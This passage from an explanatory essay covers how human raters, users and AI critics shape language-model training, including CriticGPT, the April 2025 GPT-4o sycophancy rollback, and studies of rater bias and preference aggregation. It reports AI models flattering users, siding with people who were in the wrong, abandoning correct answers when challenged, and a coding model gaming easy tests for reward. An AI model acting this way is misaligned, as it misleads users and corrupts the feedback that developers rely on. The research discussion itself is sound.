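If even experienced raters miss errors, a developer can give them a tool that also looks for errors. McAleese and colleagues describe an early one, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer, quotes suspicious passages and explains what may be wrong with them.

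Training such a critic with human feedback runs into the original problem, because raters who can't find a bug can't tell whether a critique has found it. To solve this, OpenAI had contractors put bugs into working answers and write down what they had done. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. They also tested their bugs on an existing critic and tried to make them subtle enough that it would miss them at least one time in three.

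For naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. (The Decoder reports this as a preference over ChatGPT's critiques, but the paper's abstract compares them with human ones.) For bugs that contractors had inserted, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find, and CriticGPT had an advantage because they resembled its training data.

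CriticGPT also reported far more nonexistent problems than people did. Contractors who worked with its suggestions deleted many of the bad ones. These contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They raised fewer false alarms than it did, but still more than contractors working alone. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

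The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time.

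The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and a critique may persuade a reviewer to see a fault that isn't there, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of all the "flawless" answers had serious errors. But the result shows that ChatGPT was learning from some bad answers that raters had marked as perfect, and that a second review without the critic's help would have missed many of them.

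McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings becomes more accurate, because running the whole process twice was too expensive. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. If every rater uses the same critic, they could all share its blind spots, which would do more damage than random errors.

### Later tools for checking facts

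OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was beginning to add models like CriticGPT to its rating work. The ban on AI that some of its reviewers described in 2026 suggests that the practice had not reached every project. (A company might allow its own critic and still forbid outside chatbots.)

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people checked facts in AI-written answers with and without an AI assistant. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence made them better at judging when to trust it.

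Jain and colleagues also found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence gave better results than either alone. A developer could do this by keeping the AI's rating where it is confident and sending the other answers to people. Suppose an AI rater is confident about 70% of answers and right about 95% of those, but right about only 60% of the rest, which makes it right 84.5% of the time overall. If people are right 80% of the time on every kind of answer, giving them only the doubtful ones raises the total to 90.5%. The gain disappears if people struggle with the same answers as the AI, or if the AI is confident about answers it gets wrong.

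Automatic grading takes people out of most decisions. *ClinConsensus* trained a model to apply physicians' criteria, and its agreement with two groups of physicians was 0.844 and 0.808, where 1 means complete agreement. Such a grader would also repeat any mistake the physicians shared.

### Which questions need expert raters

Expert raters add little where a program can check the whole answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct instead of seeming correct, accuracy improved and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after the ordinary training. But the check has to be thorough. Their programming model learned to pass two easy tests because passing them was enough to earn the reward. A developer may therefore need an expert to write the tests, even if nobody rates the programs.

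To check facts that anyone can look up, such as the date of a treaty, raters probably need time and good search results more than a degree. A careful rater with ten minutes and the right source should do better than a professor who skims. Most users who give an answer a thumbs-up do not check it first, so they can miss errors just as hurried raters do.

Subject knowledge should help most when an answer contains an error that an outsider would miss and no program can detect. Examples include a dangerous combination of drugs, a legal argument based on an overturned ruling, and a misused function in an obscure library. OpenAI's early raters could skip questions that called for this knowledge. The specialists its vendors now recruit could judge those answers, provided they get enough time and more than one of them reviews each difficult answer.

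Even specialists disagree on some questions. Two competent physicians can agree on a diagnosis but disagree about how strongly to warn the patient or how much detail to give a worried parent. A third physician would break the tie, but that wouldn't show which answer is better. In these cases the developer has to decide what makes an answer good or whose preferences should count, and medical expertise alone doesn't qualify raters to make either choice.

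## Users as raters: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users can also judge its answers, by giving them a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They know better than any contractor what they wanted from a conversation, and 500 million of them used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. That April, OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks to the training of GPT-4o, then withdrew the new version within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes how a sycophantic model can exploit its raters' quirks instead of improving its answers.

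### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of the update. OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models by training them further, with new demonstrations and several kinds of reward. Staff test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data.

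The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the updated model had flattered users, but it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

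OpenAI had tested the model before launch, and its scores on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of approval it had just rewarded in training. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

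Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were experienced staff who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy. But OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The launch checks didn't include a sycophancy test either. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

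OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when an A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. It had already promised, in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities. It did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though it now tells contractors to mark down flattery.

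### How clicks can outweigh another reward

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. This could happen even if the primary signal itself stayed the same, because a developer who trains on several rewards gives each one a weight, and increasing one weight reduces the influence of the other rewards.

Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the reward based on clicks scores the flattering answer two points higher. The weights add up to 100%. With a penalty weight of 0.5 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the formula given earlier yields these results:

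| Weight of users' clicks | Combined lead of the candid answer | How often the trained model is candid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 80% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 69% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 55% |
| 40% | −0.2 | 40% |

OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each reward signal or explain where the primary signal came from. If it came from a reward model trained on contractors' comparisons, paid raters had been restraining the flattery that users rewarded. But it could also have come from AI graders applying rules that employees wrote.

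### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Unlike a contractor rating the same answer, a user who asks for advice about a quarrel has something to gain from being right, and may enjoy an answer that takes their side even if the advice is bad. Users know facts about their situation that a contractor has to guess, but they may have left some of them out when asking because they were embarrassing.

Users also get no instructions on how to rate answers. One user may click thumbs-up because the answer was correct, and another because it was funny or kind. Unlike InstructGPT's raters, users usually see only one answer, so a thumbs-up for a flattering answer doesn't show whether they would have preferred a candid one.

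Finally, users decide whether to rate an answer. Suppose 10,000 people get a candid answer and 70% are satisfied, while another 10,000 get a flattering answer and 90% are satisfied. If 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users rate the answer, the candid one gets 70 thumbs up and 150 down, and the flattering one gets 90 up and 50 down. The ratings are 32% favourable for the candid answer and 64% favourable for the flattering one, so a 20-point gap in satisfaction becomes a 32-point gap in ratings. Most ratings of the candid answer are unfavourable even though most people who received it were satisfied.

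Users who rate answers may differ from other users in age, schooling or temperament. OpenAI didn't describe these users in either of its two accounts of the update. Shifting some influence from contractors to users therefore made the pool of raters much larger, but not necessarily representative.

### What OpenAI said about the cause

In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later it was more cautious. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes, including the thumbs signal, may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It thought users' feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

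*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is close to OpenAI's first account but firmer than the second, whose qualifications it leaves out. OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how new the practice was. OpenAI first described training on these ratings as something it normally did, then wrote that the update had introduced an additional reward based on them. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as to choose training examples.

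Neither account gives a sycophancy score from before or after the update, or results for a version trained without users' votes, which would have been the obvious check. The episode is good evidence that a model can please users in an A/B test and still be too sycophantic to keep, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the votes.

### Paid raters also reward agreement

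The best-known evidence on paid raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants tended to become less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer, although GPT-4 was the most robust.

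To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others stayed the same. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been trained on, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters, so the features captured much of what could be predicted.

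No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also favored truthful answers. A 56% preference is slight, but training can amplify it, as it amplified the WebGPT contractors' preference for longer answers.

Sharma and colleagues wrote answers to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. Some answers were sycophantic and agreed persuasively with the user, while others corrected the mistake with or without an explanation. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. A bare correction is not very helpful, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. The reward model usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but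 for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs and had no internet access, so some probably chose the sycophantic answer because they could not detect its error, not because they liked agreement.

### Users and crowdworkers compared

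A rater who prefers agreement is not always rewarding sycophancy, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by having an AI grader assess the user's claim as well as the answers. They examined the same Anthropic dataset and two others. One came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from different models. The other, Community Alignment, came from annotators in five countries. The table shows how often raters chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

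| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | Low-stakes claims | High-stakes claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +23.4 | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

Crowdworkers and real users liked agreement about equally overall, but real users preferred it much more strongly for invalid claims about morals or relationships, and when more was at stake. One would expect this if people tolerate flattery more when the answer concerns their own lives.

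The comparison is only suggestive, because the three groups judged different prompts, answers and models under different instructions. Some of the narrower categories may also contain only slightly more than 100 comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preferences are a weaker and more local source of sycophancy than researchers often assume. They also increased sycophancy in a small Llama model without human raters. An AI grader whose rubric emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than one whose rubric played them down.

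In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three tests. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The researchers therefore mainly blame the web text and the demonstrations, which developers choose.

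These results fit Sharma and colleagues' observation that Claude 2 showed some sycophancy before its reinforcement learning began. Raters could still be a source of that sycophancy, because they may have written some of the demonstrations. The April update differs because GPT-4o was already a finished product. OpenAI describes its updates as new rounds of later training, so the sudden increase in flattery probably came from that training, even if much of the model's usual flattery did not.

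### How people rate flattering advice

Developers who rely on users' approval need to know whether users dislike flattery when they get it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much sycophantic replies changed participants' ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

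| Rating | Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | Imagined conflict, varying its stated source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more and were more inclined to ask the same source again. Those who received these replies were also less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. Some participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair". So users can reward flattery without recognising it, and a thumbs-up records only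 that they approved of the reply.

The higher quality ratings don't show that people prefer flattery to good advice, because both chatbots in the live experiment were told what to conclude. According to the preprint of this work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A participant who had behaved well could still get the disapproving chatbot and would have had good reason to give it a low rating. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that participants often took neutral answers as agreement.

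People discussing their own conflicts also showed no stronger preference for sycophantic replies than people imagining someone else's conflict. This is weak evidence against the idea that users reward flattery mainly because the answer is about them, though a live conversation differs from a single written reply in many other ways.

The effects on judgement held across the personal traits the researchers examined. The demographic traits listed in the preprint are age, gender and race, so the experiments don't show whether graduates resist flattery better than other people. All participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may expect more or less tact from an adviser.

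Some people blame sycophantic chatbots for much worse harm than a failure to apologize. Yang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI over cases that include a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. They did not test the allegation that ChatGPT's sycophancy contributed to these deaths, and they don't connect the cases to the April update in particular.

### Sycophancy scores since the rollback

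GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the update, so going back to an earlier version did not remove the problem. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, five months before the update, and easily found posts in which it cleared people whom the Reddit forum had condemned. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who hung rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", while a human reply pointed out that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home.

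In the tests published in *Science* in March 2026, 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, sided with the user in an average of 51% of the cases where the forum had condemned the user. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, and OpenAI has released newer models since, so the results are a baseline for ChatGPT and don't describe its present behaviour.

More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages they wrote to tempt a model into agreeing when it should not. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. This average doesn't show how sycophantic any one ChatGPT model is, but the result is relevant because ChatGPT can draw on memories of its users. A model that does well in a test without such information may be more sycophantic with a user it has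 information about.

Scores from different tests can also conflict. *Social Sycophancy* ranks Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the least sycophantic of its eight models, but an earlier test ranked it the most sycophantic. The earlier test measured whether a model gave up correct answers when users objected, while *Social Sycophancy* measures how far a model protects users' self-image when giving advice. A newer ChatGPT model could therefore get better at defending correct answers in mathematics and still tell users who behaved badly that they were right.

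## Experiments that change who does the rating

Outsiders can't train copies of ChatGPT on different groups' ratings, but they can train open models this way. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did so with seven open models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*.

### Seven models and three pairs of groups

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to write as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. All participants rated answers from the same pool of 1,761 and read the same definitions, so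 the topics and instructions did not differ between groups.

The researchers list 17 training runs for each model. Most used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Six runs each used ratings from a single group, and the two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

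| Raters whose models are compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Chance would produce each of these differences at most about 1% of the time, so they are good evidence that raters' backgrounds can change a model even when everyone follows the same instructions. But the effects are modest. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as either emotionally aware or not, so 0.049 means about five more aware answers in every hundred. Training on women's toxicity ratings had no clear effect on emotional awareness.

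Ali and colleagues chose these comparisons because the groups had already rated the answers differently. Men and women disagreed about toxicity, for example, though liberals and conservatives did not clearly differ on it. A trait picked at random would probably have made less difference to the model. The researchers did not compare raters by education, so the experiment can't show whether graduates' ratings would produce a different model.

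Even the chosen groups did not differ much. According to the paper's abstract, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If a woman has a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man has about a 45% chance.

The choice of grader may also have affected the results. The models that scored higher were trained on ratings from liberal and White participants, who had found the answers less emotionally aware than conservative and Black participants did. Models may learn more from stricter raters, but it may also be that GPT-4o-mini, the grader, scores answers much as liberal and White raters do, and so gives higher scores to models trained on their ratings.

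*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives reason for this worry. It compared how 23 open models and 971 people judged whether short texts were polite, intimate or offensive. When the models were given no profile to imitate, most matched White annotators better than Black ones. All of them matched people with a college degree better than people whose education ended at high school or earlier. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 answers, too few to rule out a five-point bias.

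Eleven of the 23 models were base models, and they too matched college-educated annotators best, so a model's judgements can resemble those of graduates before anyone has rated its answers. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons with a second measure that doesn't favour evenly spread answers, as the measures in some opinion surveys of models did. However, none of the 23 models came from OpenAI.

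### Rating scales and ways of combining ratings

Decisions about how to record and combine ratings can matter more than the choice of raters. Ali and colleagues also varied these decisions, and the table shows how much each changed the models' toxicity score.

| What changed | Less toxic result | More toxic result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women | Men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points | Two points | 0.044 |
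| Combining ratings | Keep every rating | Majority vote | 0.084 |
| Combining ratings | Keep every rating | Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.203 |
| Training algorithm | DPO | GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 0.139 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking majority votes would have reduced toxicity more than twice as much as replacing men's ratings with women's.

Some of this advantage comes from having more data. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating provided roughly three times as much data as keeping one per answer. The unanimity rule discarded most of the data because raters disagreed in 85% of cases. But averaging also leaves only one rating per answer, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242). Majority voting reduced it by only 0.158, so having fewer ratings can't fully explain why it did worse.

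The likely reason is that three raters choosing among five options often pick three different ones. The researchers broke these ties at random, so a majority vote was much like picking one rater at random. Picking one rater reduced toxicity by 0.146, close to the result for majority voting. Majority voting might do better with ten raters per answer, or with only two options.

The comparison of scales has a similar weakness. Ali and colleagues created the two-point ratings by converting the five-point ones and leaving out the neutral ones, rather than asking people to rate again, so the two-point version also had less data. Toxicity is also only one measure of a model, and the method that reduces it most may still reflect one group's idea of what is toxic.

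### Letting different people choose the model

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues varied who chooses between finished models instead of who trains them. In late 2023 they asked 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening message, received up to four answers from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest.

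The design removes two complications that affect OpenAI's data. Participants received no rules about what makes an answer good, so their ratings reflect their own taste instead of a company's instructions. The researchers also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which limited the effect of a preference for longer answers.

Participants' backgrounds affected what they talked about. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did. Kirk and colleagues tested for links between personal traits and topics, and 11% of those tests were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. ChatGPT's first trainers may therefore also have chosen subjects that reflected their backgrounds.

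People in different places also preferred different models. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Rankings varied by subject too. The model Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly when people could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these shifts may be noise, because even random groups of 100 participants often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

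Kirk and colleagues then simulated a company that lets a panel choose its model. They drew panels from representative samples of Americans and Britons, picked the model each panel rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited other people. Panels of ten picked worse models more often than panels of 100. Panels of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited the public less well than those picked by representative panels of the same size.

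Panels of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but their choices left people who weren't white worse off. A developer who looked only at overall satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panels and missed this difference.

No model was the top choice of most American participants. When the most popular model was among the four opening answers, participants rated it highest 45% of the time, well above the roughly 25% expected for a model of average appeal.

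These panels chose between existing models, so the results are better evidence about product tests than about training. None of the panels was made up only of graduates. The participants were all English speakers and, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

### Varied raters and similar answers

A more varied group of raters can't teach a model much if the answers they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, gives the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, a religious rater's choice between them can't show that the rater wanted a religious one.

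To find out how common this problem is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each country's sample was representative by age, gender, region and education. For each of 60 everyday prompts, the researchers wrote or edited three answers, one balanced and two expressing opposite values, and added an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama. Their main analysis used two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression.

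People's choices varied widely within every country, but those of the 21 language models tested did not. In English, the models nearly always gave answers on the secular and self-expressive side, which covered the positions of only 41% of participants. The 41% figure excludes cases where people chose Llama's ordinary answer, so it may exaggerate how unhappy people are with what models normally write.

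The researchers then had each model write four answers to the same prompt, as a developer would when collecting comparisons. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer with traditional values. In the other 85%, no rater could express a preference for such an answer. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably help.

When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They also tried four ways of teaching models to favour particular values. All four worked poorly with PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 different models, and much better with the deliberately varied ones. Zhang and colleagues used this prompting method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

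Experiments that change only the raters may therefore underestimate how much people's values differ. If OpenAI's contractors ranked answers as uniform as those in Zhang and colleagues' tests, replacing the contractors with a cross-section of the public would have changed ChatGPT less than one might expect, particularly on subjects such as religion.

### Differences between groups and between people

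A rater's demographic group poorly predicts how that person will rate an answer. Occhipinti and colleagues cite research in which people's past ratings or stated values predicted their judgements better than demographic labels did. In POPQUORN, the dataset described earlier, education made no significant difference to how offensive people found online comments.

Even a person's own earlier rating is not a good predictor of their next one. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

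A second dataset contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When a person rated two requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Careless reading probably explains some of these cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

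The researchers tried to use raters' demographic, political and psychological traits to predict who would rate inconsistently, with almost no success. This result is about consistency, and doesn't show that different groups like the same answers. But inconsistent ratings limit how well any description of a person, including their education, can predict a single judgement.

Raters' inconsistency should average out over many ratings if it is random. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of it is not, because the less consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the 13-point difference may come from the scale itself, since someone who scores almost every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

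Groups can differ reliably on average even though individuals are hard to predict. Suppose that 50% of women and 45% of men prefer answer A to answer B, and that half of the raters are women. The best way to guess a rater's choice is to always guess B, which is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing the rater's sex wouldn't improve on that, because B is still the best guess for a man, and either guess is right half the time for a woman. Yet with 2,500 independent ratings from each group, chance would produce a gap of at least five points less than once in a thousand times if men and women had the same preferences.

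Training depends on these averages, so a model can pick up a difference that is too small to identify anyone. If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight is 0.5, then by the formula given earlier it would give answer A 50% of the time after training on women's choices and 40% after training on men's. With a weight of 0.25, the 40% falls to 31%. Ali and colleagues measured smaller differences between their models, of three to five points.

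### How the Borda count treats a minority

Developers usually pool everyone's ratings, and the rule for combining them determines how much a minority's preferences count. Standard reward modelling follows the Borda count, which scores an answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to each rival and so ignores how strongly they feel.

In the college assistant example, suppose 80 of 100 students come from better-off families and 20 from poorer ones, and that we could measure in points what each answer is worth to them.

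| Answer | Worth to each better-off student | Worth to each poorer student | Average worth | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, omits the Pell Grant | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 90% |
| Short, omits the Pell Grant | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 40% |
| Explains the Pell Grant | 8 | 30 | 12.4 | 20% |

The answer about the grant does the most good on average, but it has the lowest Borda count. If it were worth 300 points to each poorer student instead of 30, its Borda count would still be 20%, because those students already rank it first.

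Siththaranjan and colleagues express the difference in a general formula:

score of answer a = average over types of rater z of g_z(u(a, z))

Here u(a, z) is what answer a is worth to raters of type z. For average worth, g_z leaves this number unchanged. For the Borda count, g_z replaces it with the share of alternatives worth less to those raters. If the worth of the alternatives roughly follows a bell curve, that share follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so very good and very bad answers affect the Borda count less than they affect average worth.

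Recruiting more poorer students would help only slowly. In this example, the answer about the grant has the highest average worth once poorer students make up more than about 9% of the pool, but it doesn't have the highest Borda count until they make up more than two thirds. So a pool that matched the population exactly could still train a model to leave the grant out.

Numerical ratings, like those from PRISM's slider, can record how much a difference matters to a person. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are. Project Lily's scores have the same problem.

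*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a further difficulty. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write almost any answer, and its answers change during training. The result therefore depends partly on which answers the developer collected, since no voting rule can select an answer that mentions the grant if none in the set does.

### What raters are for

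Ali and colleagues' results leave open which group's ratings a developer should use. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on why the developer wants ratings. Raters may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to rate. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority because of whom they represent, which gives the developer reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees.

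| Purpose | Suitable raters | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Treat it as error |
| Supply evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | Usually settle on one verdict |
| Supply evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Preserve the proportions |
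| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Use a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

Coyne counts InstructGPT as an example of raters extending the designers' judgement, because OpenAI hired raters who agreed with its researchers and gave them rules to follow. If raters serve that purpose, they don't need to represent the public. Coyne would even expect them to resemble the designers demographically. Most of the raters who answered OpenAI's survey were not from the United States, so OpenAI seems to have used testing and instructions to get agreement from raters who mostly didn't share its staff's nationality. They may have resembled the staff in having degrees.

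In its early work, Anthropic instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not select them for agreement with its researchers. Coyne classifies this as gathering evidence.

Mixing the purposes can make instructions ambiguous. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take "harmless" to mean harmless by OpenAI's standards, their own, or their community's. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why raters often disagree. If so, some differences between groups may reflect different readings of the task.

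A developer that removes raters for disagreeing with it also can't claim that the remaining raters represent the public. Coyne warns that companies could use such a claim to shift responsibility for harmful answers onto raters who never had the power to decide.

Coyne argues that raters can have authority over the company that pays them, because governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone, and a developer could do the same. But a law often protects an agency's independence, while a company can usually change its own arrangements when it dislikes a result.

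Coyne recommends using different raters for different parts of the job. Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT how much medicine to give a child with a fever. A pharmacist should check the dose, since that takes professional training. A representative sample of parents could judge whether the warning sounds too alarming, and a pool made up only of graduates would be a poor choice for this. OpenAI's staff might decide whether ChatGPT should give doses for children at all, and contractors could then apply that decision to similar questions.

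Representative samples are expensive, but Occhipinti and colleagues' experiment suggests that having an AI play the missing groups instead would backfire. When they gave models trained to follow instructions a demographic profile to adopt, the models' judgements moved closer to the real ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for judgements of offensiveness.

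A developer can also ask the public about the rules instead of the answers. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic tried in 2023, members of the public choose the principles that an AI grader applies. OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec in 2025. People may have more influence this way than by rating answers, because one rule can affect every judgement that contractors or AI graders make under it. By Coyne's definition, though, participants in OpenAI's consultation had authority only if the company had agreed to accept changes it disliked. If OpenAI chose which suggestions to adopt, the participants supplied evidence about the public's preferences, but employees still made the decision.
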